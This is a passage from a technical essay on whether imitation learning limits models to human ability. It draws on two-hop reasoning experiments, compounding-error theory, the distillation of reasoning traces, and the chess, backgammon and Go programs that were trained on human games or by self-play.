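The second switch lowers the reading by 4 and the third lowers it by 2. The answer is correct only if the effects are additive, and Cunningham assumes both the people and the model know that they are. Given that assumption, the model can answer a question that neither person can. This is skill generalisation, and unlike the other two modes, it requires the model to go outside the support of its training data.

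Abreu and colleagues tested it with two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. One expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider governs that place. Only someone who knows both can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. Each expert knew a single group of facts, this time without errors. The model, a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, trained on 6 million paragraphs about individual facts and on up to 80,000 two-hop facts. For each of these two-hop facts, a single expert knew both parts. The researchers then tested the model on two-hop facts whose parts were known by different experts.

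| Method | Correct answers to two-hop questions no expert could answer |
|---|---|
| Guessing the commonest answer of the right type | 20% |
| Training on all 80,000 two-hop examples | 34% |
| The same, with the individual facts phrased in varied ways | 37% |
| Writing down the linking fact before answering | Over 60% |

The models knew nearly all the individual facts, so most of their errors came from failing to combine them. Adding more two-hop examples steadily improved results. Varying the wording of the individual facts helped slightly, but varying the wording of the two-hop examples had no effect. The largest gain came from letting the model write out the linking entity, Galadron Abyss in the example above. Abreu and colleagues point out that this reduces generalisation to selection, because the model then only has to answer two ordinary questions in turn, each of which some expert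 can answer.

They also offer a theoretical reason why a model might learn to combine facts. It could memorise every two-hop example in one large table, or it could store the individual facts and look up two in a row. If training always favours the smaller table, the model will combine facts as soon as

number of two-hop examples ≥ number of individual facts + a fixed cost for combining them.

The experiment had 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts. Unless combining two facts is as complex as storing more than 25,000 of them, the general method is the simpler solution, and the model should have learned it. Its 34% accuracy suggests that real training does not favour the simpler solution that reliably.

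Other experiments confirm that models have difficulty combining facts without writing anything down. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned in extra training, but could succeed when one of the two was real. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a standard transformer answered almost no two-hop questions if the linking entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example. They also designed networks that process the input twice and pass the linking entity to the second round as if it were a token of text. Two of their three designs answered these questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. When the designs were trained to predict every token, as language models are, their accuracy rose and then declined.

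Scale improves performance on two-hop questions, but slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on two-hop questions about birth years. Only the largest transformers, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50% accuracy, and most of the others were close to guessing. Even the largest lost most of their advantage when 500 tokens of background text came first. Without the background text, all of the models answered the one-step version almost perfectly.

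Leading commercial models do better on facts they learned in their main training. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium, and had them answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly. The much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. Greenblatt wrote the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Gemini's written reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt suppressed it with a workaround and warns of a small chance that some hidden reasoning took place.

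A person with an encyclopedia could easily answer any of these questions. They matter because they isolate the step of joining two facts that no single writer put together. A model has much less trouble joining facts when it can write out intermediate steps. But a two-hop question supplies the connection. Without such a question, the model still has to decide which of the millions of facts it knows are worth combining.

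Cunningham suggests translation as a more natural example. A model that has learned two languages from different people could in principle translate between them even if nobody speaks both. As of 2023, Cunningham knew of no explicit confirmation of this.

### Cunningham's five mechanisms

Cunningham lists five ways an imitator can beat people. Three of them closely match the three modes in Abreu and colleagues' framework, which they acknowledge does not cover discovering new skills. The last column of the table uses Cunningham's grades, in which "strong" means matching or beating the best individual overall and "super-strong" means matching or beating the best person on each separate question.

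| Mechanism | Source of the advantage | Corresponding mode | Highest grade, according to Cunningham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Errors cancel out across answers | Denoising | Strong |
| Specialisation | Each answer resembles that of someone who knows the subject | Selection | Strong |
| Interpolation | Knowledge from several people answers a new question | Generalisation | Super-strong |
| Priors | The model starts from better assumptions about the world | None | Super-strong |
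| Tacit knowledge | The model learns judgements that people make but cannot explain | None | Super-strong |

Like averaging, voting sometimes reaches the super-strong grade, which is better than the table suggests. In the example with three chess players who make three different mistakes, if each player gets one try, at least one of them finds the best move seven times out of eight. The model at low temperature finds it every time, so it beats even the best player on each question. Specialisation can at most tie with the best person on each question, because every answer the model selects is one that someone in the data already gives.

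Priors are roughly the same as a network's inductive bias. Cunningham had no clear example of a language model that beat people because of better priors, but cited research going back to the 1950s in which simple statistical formulas using a few cues made better clinical judgements than experts. The neuroscience test, in which models picked out real results more often than experts did, may be a more recent example, but it can't show whether the models did better because of better priors or because they were trained on far more papers than the experts had read.

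A model can also outperform people by drawing on their tacit knowledge of what is good. People can often recognise a persuasive text or a beautiful picture without being able to make one. If a model learns to predict their judgements accurately, a program can search many texts or pictures for the one they would rate highest. The result may be better than anything the raters could have made. This requires more than imitating what people produce, because the search selects for high ratings rather than typical human output.

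## Copying the results of human thinking without the thinking

A model that imitates people can also do worse than all of them. Small mistakes can lead it into situations its training data never covered, and the data often contain people's conclusions without the thinking that led to them.

Imitation learning means training a model to reproduce recorded behaviour. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the model learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation, such as how far a driver turned the wheel given the view of the road. Next-token prediction is a special case in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) explains that imitation learning does not generally aim to outperform the demonstrator. Much of the theory is therefore about how far the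 imitator falls short.

### How one slip leads to others

Good drivers stay near the middle of their lane, so recordings of them contain few views from the edge of the road. A model that copies them may steer slightly wrong and drift towards the edge. It has hardly trained on views from there, so it is more likely to steer wrong again, a problem known as compounding error.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the situations that the demonstrator meets, the imitator chooses a different action with an average probability of ε. Then

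imitator's expected cost ≤ demonstrator's expected cost + T²ε.

A model with a 1% error rate could make up to 100² × 0.01 = 100 extra mistakes over 100 steps, or one at every step. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, it would make only 100 × 0.01 = 1 on average. With an error rate of 0.1%, the two figures would be 10 and 0.1.

The worst case can really occur. An imitator that always gets the first step wrong, but would get the other 99 right in the demonstrator's place, has an average error rate of 1%. If the first mistake takes it somewhere it cannot cope, it fails at all 100 steps. Other patterns do less damage:

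| What happens after a slip, with a 1% error rate over 100 steps | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|
| The imitator recovers at once | 1 |
| Every answer is wrong until a second slip reverses the first | 29 |
| The imitator never recovers, and the first slip can come at any step | 37 |
| The imitator never recovers, and the slip always comes at the first step | 100 |

The second row follows from a formula in earlier work on predicting sequences, cited in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011). Tracking whether a count is odd or even has this pattern, because one mistake makes every later answer wrong until another mistake cancels it.

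Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called DAgger. The imitator attempts the task, the demonstrator labels each situation the imitator reached with the right action, and the imitator trains again on the enlarged dataset. The extra cost is then at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the imitator reaches. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards, so it is small when the demonstrator can recover within a few steps. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

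The people who wrote the web can't go through a language model's drafts in this way, though a stronger model can. A language model's errors do seem to make further errors more likely when they remain in the text it is continuing, according to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). Keeping only the most recent steps in the text let models carry out much longer tasks, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on older steps. Telling the models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. Imitation may be part of the cause, because a text that already contains mistakes probably comes from a careless writer. Karvonen's chess network similarly played worse after random opening moves.

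### Whether errors have to compound

The bound of Ross and Bagnell takes the error rate per step as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead consider the probability that the imitator departs from the demonstrator at any point in a run. Both are in the same situations until the first departure, so this probability is the same whether we measure it on the demonstrator's runs or the imitator's. Suppose it is 1% for a run of 100 steps. Even if every step of a run with a departure were a mistake, the average would be 0.01 × 100 = 1 mistake per run, the same as in the linear case.

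They prove that training with the cross-entropy loss, which language models use, keeps this probability low if there are enough demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ,

imitator's shortfall ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest total reward for a run and |Π| is the number of possible behaviours the learner chooses among. The number of steps does not appear directly. If each step can earn a reward of 1, R equals the number of steps and the limit grows linearly. If there is a single mark at the end, such as for a correct answer, it does not grow with length at all.

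The result depends on three conditions. The imitator must be able to represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. It must also use the same weights at every step, as transformers do, or the number of possible behaviours grows with the length of the task. The demonstrator must always act the same way in the same situation, which people do not. If the demonstrator varies and every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the number of steps. If the only reward comes at the end, the number needed still does not depend on the task's length, but the imitator's shortfall shrinks more slowly as demonstrations are added.

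In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave each imitator the same network design as the expert network it copied, so the first condition held. The imitator's shortfall changed little with longer runs for a simulated walking figure or the Atari game Beamrider. But it grew with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings required a more complex expert.

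A language model probably cannot represent the distribution of all human text exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors can then grow with the length of the text again, even if the network could represent a much better model than the one training finds. It proves that every training method that adds up a separate loss for each token has this weakness in the worst case. Another method avoids it in theory but requires impractical amounts of computation. Robots face a more serious problem because their movements vary continuously. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that their errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this.

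Compounding error is therefore a risk on long tasks, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on ability. More demonstrations reduce it, and so does learning to recover from mistakes.

### What the record leaves out

More demonstrations do not help when the demonstrator acted on information missing from the record. The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* points out that when a demonstrator knows more than the model, the model learns to express more confidence than its own knowledge supports.

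Suppose a doctor examines patients with stomach pain and always identifies the cause, which is appendicitis in 70% of cases and an infection in the other 30%. The notes record the pain and the diagnosis, but not what the doctor felt during the examination. A model that learns from these notes can only reproduce the two diagnoses in the same proportions. It will be right in

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

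of cases, or 70% if it always gives the more common diagnosis. Because the notes never express any doubt, the model will sound as certain as the doctor.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, train programs on recordings that show the situations an expert passed through but not what the expert did. The programs infer the missing actions by trying out their own and comparing the results. They also receive rewards, which allow them to surpass a mediocre expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that without a reward or some other correction, the quality of the demonstrations sets a performance "ceiling".

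Written text often leaves out the thinking that produced it. A mathematician may try a dozen approaches and publish only the one that worked. A model trained on the proof has to predict its first line from the theorem alone, although the writer chose that line already knowing how the proof would end. Yudkowsky uses such cases to argue that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. But a model that lacks the extra ability will learn to guess, producing lines that only look like the start of a proof. Published proofs also contain few wrong turns, so the model gets few examples of someone noticing a mistake and going back, a skill it needs to stop its errors from compounding.

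### Copying ChatGPT's answers

In 2023, many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by training open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), using models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights. They trained the models on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens, drawn from tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations and answers that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

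On tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics, however, adding imitation data brought little improvement and sometimes lowered the scores. The crowd workers had mostly rewarded style. When asked about a reinforcement learning method, one imitator produced an overview, a numbered list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

As with the doctor's notes, one likely reason is that ChatGPT's answers contained facts but not the training through which it had learned them. An imitator that didn't know the facts could still learn to write confident sentences of the right kind.

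Training on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in one factual test did greatly improve the score on that test. Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation could not cheaply close the gap in ability. Their result applies to small models of that time, trained mostly on finished answers to a wide range of questions.

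### Copying written-out reasoning

Imitation worked much better once the teacher's output included its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model of the same name that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek used the model to generate 800,000 training examples, then trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on them without reinforcement learning. The paper calls this distillation, which means training a student model on a teacher model's output. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use that word only when the student learns the teacher's full probabilities. By that definition, DeepSeek's smaller models were imitators, because they learned only from the text.

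The table shows how often a single answer was correct on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3% | 32.9% |
| Student with 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 16.9% |
| Student with 7 billion weights | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 57.2% |
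| 32-billion-weight model after reinforcement learning instead of imitation | 47.0% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 65.9% |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o in mathematics but only half as high in programming. The student with 32 billion weights did much better than a model of the same size that was trained with reinforcement learning and never saw the teacher's reasoning.

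Far fewer examples can be enough. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), training on 920 of R1's reasoning traces raised a 32-billion-weight model's score from 16.8% to 61.2% on AIME 2024 and from 8.3% to 50.0% on AIME 2025. The best comparable model trained by reinforcement learning alone used 17,000 problems and scored 50.6% and 32.9% on the same two competitions. But small sets do not always work as well. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), a 32-billion-weight student trained on a small, selected set of traces scored 87% on an easier mathematics test, close to the 91% scored by DeepSeek's student of the same size, but only 37% on AIME, where DeepSeek's student scored 83%. Smaller students did even worse.

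These results do not directly contradict the ChatGPT study. The newer students started from stronger base models, and most of the tests were in mathematics and programming, where the training examples were concentrated. Imitation had also worked on narrow tasks in the earlier study. Comparing the two sets of results therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from including the reasoning.

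### Traces from models and traces from people

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, tested the effect of the reasoning more directly. They trained the same 32-billion-weight base model separately on different sets of solutions to the same 50 problems, then tested each resulting model on 256 competition problems. One set came from QwQ, a reasoning model, and another came from volunteers with experience in mathematics competitions, whom the researchers asked to write down their thinking in detail.

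| Training examples | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50 traces from QwQ | 19.3% |
| 50 traces from QwQ with wrong final answers | 21.2% |
| 4,953 solutions from a model without long reasoning | 11.5% |
| 50 solutions by people, first version | 5.5% |
| 50 solutions by people, fourth version | 4.5% |

Traces with wrong answers helped the student as much as traces with correct ones. Removing phrases such as "but wait" also made little difference, so the student was not just copying expressions of doubt. Du and colleagues argue that so few examples could hardly have taught the student much new knowledge and must have changed how it approached problems. If so, the base model already had most of the mathematics it needed, and much of that presumably came from human text.

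The volunteers' solutions hardly helped. The base model had scored 5.4% with just 20 of QwQ's traces in its prompt and no training. Du and colleagues noticed that people usually write a solution after they have solved the problem, and often put conclusions before the steps that led to them. For the fourth version, they rearranged the steps into the order someone might discover them, but the score did not improve. They suspect that differences in style between the volunteers also made the solutions harder to learn from. QwQ and the student are from the same model family, which may have made QwQ's traces easier to imitate. With only 50 problems, the experiment cannot show that human reasoning is unsuitable for training, and the researchers still expect that carefully prepared human examples could work.

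The successful traces were therefore not records of human thought. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct answers and the required format. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning grew longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no worked solutions at this stage. DeepSeek trained R1 itself first on thousands of examples in a more conversational, human style, and then also by reinforcement learning. Such training may create new abilities or only make existing ones more reliable, but in either case the distilled students do not show that a model could have learned the same reasoning from the human record alone.

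The student models also scored below their teacher when each gave a single answer. With a majority vote over 64 of its own answers, the 32-billion-weight student scored 83.3% on AIME 2024, above R1's 79.8% for single answers. But voting also raised R1's score, to 86.7%.

Students can improve further if they do more than imitate. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a 7-billion-weight student whose AIME 2024 score rose from 55.5% to 69.8% after reinforcement learning, about the same score as DeepSeek's distilled student with twice as many weights. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes how a model can improve its basic abilities without a stronger teacher, by training on synthetic text it generates from a fixed amount of human data. DeepSeek's researchers considered distillation economical and effective, but thought going beyond human intelligence might still require stronger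 base models and more reinforcement learning.

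## Chess, backgammon and Go programs that learned from human games

Since the 1980s, programmers have been able to choose between having a game program copy human players and letting it learn from the results of its own games. Games are useful for comparing the two methods because a match measures playing strength directly, without relying on anyone's opinion of the moves.

### Fitting a chess program to grandmasters' moves

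Deep Thought was a chess computer that a team at Carnegie Mellon University built in the late 1980s. It looked ahead through possible continuations of the game and scored the positions it reached with an evaluation function:

E(P) = A₁F₁(P) + A₂F₂(P) + …

Each F is a feature of the position P, such as the number of white pawns minus the number of black pawns, and each A is the weight of that feature. The team started with guesses for the about 100 weights, then fitted them to the winners' moves in 868 games between grandmasters.

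Nobody knows the true value of most chess positions, so the tuning program used the moves of winning grandmasters as a substitute. It skipped the first few moves of each game, then took every position in which the winner had to move and scored each legal move by looking three plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player). If another move scored higher than the grandmaster's, the program shifted the weights to favour the grandmaster's move, using a standard method for fitting equations to data. It then went through all the games again with the new weights.

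Agreement with the grandmasters usually kept rising for 20 to 30 rounds, but the weights that produced the strongest play came after 10 to 15. *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation* (Gomboc, Marsland and Buro, 2004) reports the team's finding that agreeing with grandmasters and playing strongly were "not really the same thing".

One likely reason is that 868 games contain few examples of the rarer features, so the later rounds may have fitted chance patterns in those games. Another is that a record of moves shows which move a grandmaster preferred, but not by how much. As the tuning went on, the scores of good and bad moves grew closer. The program matched more of the grandmasters' choices and played slightly better, but also more erratically, so the team added a correction to keep the scores apart.

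The program did learn from the human games a rule that chess players knew but its designers had not programmed. When the team let the tuning change whole tables of values, the reward for advancing a pawn became steeper near the centre of the board and levelled off towards the far edge.

In real games, Deep Thought searched at least nine plies ahead, three times as far as during tuning. This search made the machine strong, and the human games only refined the scores it gave to positions at the end of the search. Gomboc and colleagues measured the effect of search in a later program, Crafty, using 649,698 positions that experts had marked with judgements such as "white has a clear advantage". They compared how Crafty and the experts ranked pairs of positions, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means complete agreement. Agreement rose from 0.21 when Crafty searched one ply ahead to 0.58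 at seven plies, although its evaluation function stayed the same. The Deep Thought team's next machine, Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

### One backgammon network, two kinds of training

*Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1991) compared human data with self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself, for training backgammon networks. In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a board, and a player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back. Tesauro's networks received the position of every checker and estimated the probability that White would win. To move, the program tried every legal play and chose the one with the best estimate.

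Some networks learned from more than 15,000 positions with moves by human experts. Others, with the same design and the same inputs, started from random weights and learned by self-play. After each move in a self-play game, the training program changed the weights by

α × (P(t+1) − P(t)) × sum over positions k up to t of 0.7^(t−k) × gradient of P(k).

P(t) is the estimate for position t, α is a small constant, and the gradient is the change in the weights that would raise the estimate for position k fastest. Suppose the estimate for White goes from 0.60 to 0.70 after a move. The network then raises its estimate for the position before the move slightly. It makes the same correction to the position before that at 0.7 times the strength, and to the one before that at 0.49 times. At the end of the game, the real result (1 if White won and 0 if Black won) replaces the next estimate. Over many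 games, information about who won spreads back from the final positions to the opening.

The method did not look promising, because the untrained networks played so badly that a game could last thousands of moves instead of the normal 50 to 60. Tesauro tested the trained networks in 10,000-game matches against Gammontool, a program typical of those on sale at the time.

| Player | Games won against Gammontool |
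|---|---|
| Untrained network | About 1% |
| Human beginner | About 40% |
| Best network trained on expert positions | 59.4% |
| Decent intermediate human player | About 60% |
| Best network trained by self-play | 66.2% |
| Self-play network with added expert features | 73% |
| Human expert | About 75% |

In 10,000 games against each other, the self-play network won 55% and the expert-trained network 45%. The expert-trained network also played well below the level of the experts it learned from. Tesauro noticed that it had picked up their tendency to block the opponent, which often led to complicated positions that it could not evaluate accurately. This is an example of the compounding error that generally affects models trained by imitation. The self-play network tended to run and attack, which was less like expert play, but it had trained on the positions that this style produced.

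The two networks had the same design but different amounts of training data. The best self-play network trained on 200,000 games, or 10 million positions at 50 moves per game, which is several hundred times as many as the expert-trained network had. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the human examples' quality from the effect of their scarcity. But scarcity is itself one disadvantage of human data, because a program can keep playing games after experts would tire of labelling positions.

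Self-play also worked well when combined with human knowledge. Tesauro's earlier program Neurogammon had learned from expert games and used hand-designed features, such as the strength of a blockade. It won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. The self-play network without such features played about as well as Neurogammon. Adding Neurogammon's features to a larger self-play network produced the 73% in the table, and this combination became TD-Gammon.

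*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports later versions' results against some of the world's best players. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games, version 2.0 lost 7 over 38, and version 2.1 lost 1 over 40. The former world champion Bill Robertie thought version 2.1 would be the favourite against anyone in a long session, partly because it never got tired. Kit Woolsey, another leading player, thought its judgement was far better than his own in complex positions, but that people could still do better in some technical positions by calculating.

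TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For 30 years, nearly all experts had responded to certain opening rolls, such as a 2 and a 1, by "slotting", which leaves a checker exposed in the hope of building a strong point next turn. TD-Gammon instead split its two rearmost checkers. To compare the two plays, it finished the game from each position thousands of times with different dice, and splitting did better. Some top players tried splitting and won tournaments with it, and slotting almost disappeared.

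A program that only imitated the experts of 1990 would have learned to slot, and sampling its moves at a low temperature would have made it slot more often. Self-play could correct this mistake because the dice and the rules, not expert opinion, determined who won.

### Predicting human moves in Go and chess

Go was much harder for computers than backgammon or chess. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. There are hundreds of possible moves, and it is hard to tell who is ahead. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), Maddison, Huang and colleagues trained networks to predict human players' moves in 160,000 games from KGS, an online Go server. The best network chose the human player's move in 55% of test positions. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, did so in about 52% of a sample of the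 same positions.

The networks then played against GnuGo, an older program, by simply making the move they considered most likely.

| Network | Human moves predicted | Games won against GnuGo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 layers, 128 filters | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 layers | 55.2% | 97.2% |

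The networks that were better at predicting human moves also played better, which was not the case in Deep Thought's later rounds of tuning. The weaker networks lacked knowledge that most human players have, so learning to predict human moves also improved their play.

Maddison and colleagues also told the network the rank of the player whose move it had to predict. KGS has more games by weaker players than by stronger ones, so without this information the network would mostly have imitated weaker players. When they set the rank to 1 dan, the lowest master grade, the network won 49% of games against a fixed opponent, and when they set it to 9 dan, the highest, it won 68%. Asking a model to imitate a more able character works with this kind of label because ranks are based on game results.

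But the network won only 11% of its games against Pachi, a search-based program, when Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations per move. Adding a similar search to the network produced a player that beat the network alone in 87% of games.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a family of chess models designed to play like people of a chosen strength, mistakes included, rather than as well as possible. Each of its nine networks was trained on 12 million online games between players in one rating band, and the bands ran from about 1100 to about 1900. Each network was most accurate at predicting the moves of players rated close to its own band, and the highest accuracy was 52.9%. Stockfish matched at most 41% of the human moves, and Leela, which had learned by self-play and used nearly the same kind of network as Maia, matched at most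 46%.

Limiting Stockfish to a shallow search makes it weaker but doesn't make it play more like a human. The shallow versions still predicted strong players' moves better than weak players', and the 15-ply version predicted players of nearly every level better than the 5-ply version. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small search to Maia, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, because search finds better moves that the people in Maia's data often did not play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also note that 12 million games of self-play are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength. A similar network trained on the same number of human games became a good model of an ordinary player, because that is what the training rewarded.

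### How search improves on a network's own choice

DeepMind's AlphaGo used two networks in its search. One learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through self-play, while the other learned to predict who would win. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1 in March 2016. So a program that started from human games had surpassed a top professional before DeepMind tried to do without such games.

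*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that uses a single network with two outputs. For any position, the network gives each move a probability P and estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

Before each move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. A simulation starts at that position and follows the move with the highest score at each step, where

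score = Q + c × P × √n / (1 + N).

N is the number of simulations that have tried the move, n is the total for all the moves in that position, Q is the average estimate from the simulations that tried the move, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network estimates the position's value, and the program includes this estimate in the Q of every move that led there. After the last simulation, the program favours the moves it has tried most often.

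A simplified example shows how this can change which move is played. Suppose there are only two possible moves, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, but the positions after A are always worth 0.1 and those after B always 0.5. With c = 1, the first 12 simulations try A. By then B's score has grown to 0.1 × √12, or 0.35, just above A's 0.34, so the 13th simulation tries B and returns the higher value. After 1,600 simulations, about 1,500 have gone to B. The program therefore plays B almost every time, whereas the same network, with the same weights, would have played A nine times in ten without the search.

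The search can evaluate a position more accurately than the network alone because it looks ahead to later positions, which are often easier to judge. A player may not see that a group of stones is in danger until a few moves before its capture. Once a game is over, the rules determine the winner, so no estimate is needed.

### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

AlphaGo Zero learns by repeating a cycle that starts with random weights and no human games:

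1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, searching before every move. The program adds some randomness so that it also tries unusual moves.
2. For each position, the program records how often the search tried each move and which side eventually won.
3. The network trains to predict both.
4. The updated network, with search, plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over and produces the next games.

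(The real program runs these steps in parallel.) The loss in step 3 is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a small penalty on large weights.

Here z is the game's actual result, v is the network's estimate of it, π(a) is the share of the search that went to move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for that move. The middle term is a cross-entropy loss, the same kind used to train language models. AlphaGo Zero's network therefore also learns by imitation, but it imitates a stronger player, its own network with search added. That player improves whenever the network does, while the standard of play in a database of human games stays fixed at the level of the people who played them.

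Tesauro warned in 1995 that self-play might get stuck in games without dice. A program that always plays the same way encounters few positions, and it could settle on a terrible strategy that works only against itself. The randomness in step 1 serves the same purpose as dice.

### AlphaGo Zero against its human-trained twin

The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that program 100 games to 0.

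Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture to predict human moves in games from KGS. On professional games, this network predicted 54.3% of the moves, and the self-taught one predicted only 49.0%. With search added to both, the human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours of training, despite being worse at predicting human moves. In 2014, when Go networks were weaker than good amateurs, those that predicted human moves better also played better, but above a certain strength, the best move is more often one that people do not play.

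The self-taught network was also better at predicting who would win professional games, with a squared error of 0.177 against 0.207, according to the paper's data tables. It agreed with professionals' moves 49% of the time, though it had never seen a human game. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences, then came to favor variations that nobody had known. Yet it was slow to learn ladders, which are long chases that human beginners learn about early.

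The KGS games were played by amateurs, so the comparison shows only that self-play beat imitation of amateurs, not of the best professionals. However, there are far fewer professional games, and the self-taught player soon surpassed programs that had beaten professionals.

A second version with a larger network trained for 40 days and played 29 million games. The table gives Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four.

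| Program | Elo rating | Human games in training | Result against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | No | None reported |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Yes, at the start | Beat top professionals 60–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Yes, at the start | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Yes, at the start | Beat Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | No | None reported |

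AlphaGo Master is the most important example for the ceiling argument. It first learned from human games, then trained with the same self-play method as AlphaGo Zero, and beat the strongest professionals in 60 online games without a loss. Starting from human data did not limit it to human ability. Applied to Go, premise 4, that training after the imitation stage adds no new ability, would be false.

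AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89 to 11 in a 100-game match. The result doesn't prove that human data does harm, though people often cite it as proof, because Master also used features designed by hand and an older way of evaluating positions. Silver and colleagues do not report a version that differs from AlphaGo Zero only in starting from human data. They wrote cautiously that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained to copy it.

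The last row shows how much of the strength came from search during play. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's rating dropped by 2,130 points, to a little below that of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui. A language model that answers without written reasoning is more like this network alone than the full program.

### A chess model that learned from an engine

Imitation can also produce superhuman play if the demonstrator is superhuman. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million online chess games between people and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced about 15 billion examples. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. It played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without search.

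The model reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. This shows that a network can learn, without searching, much of what another program works out by search. It doesn't show that a model can surpass people by copying them, because the human games supplied only the positions and the engine evaluated them.

The model remained weaker than its teacher, Stockfish. Against other programs, the model was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2713, so Stockfish would score about 92% of the points against it. Ratings against people and against programs are not directly comparable, since the two groups of players rarely meet. The model also needed some help from Stockfish to finish won games, because it tended to switch between several winning plans. Ruoss and colleagues write that the method is unlikely to outperform its teacher by much.

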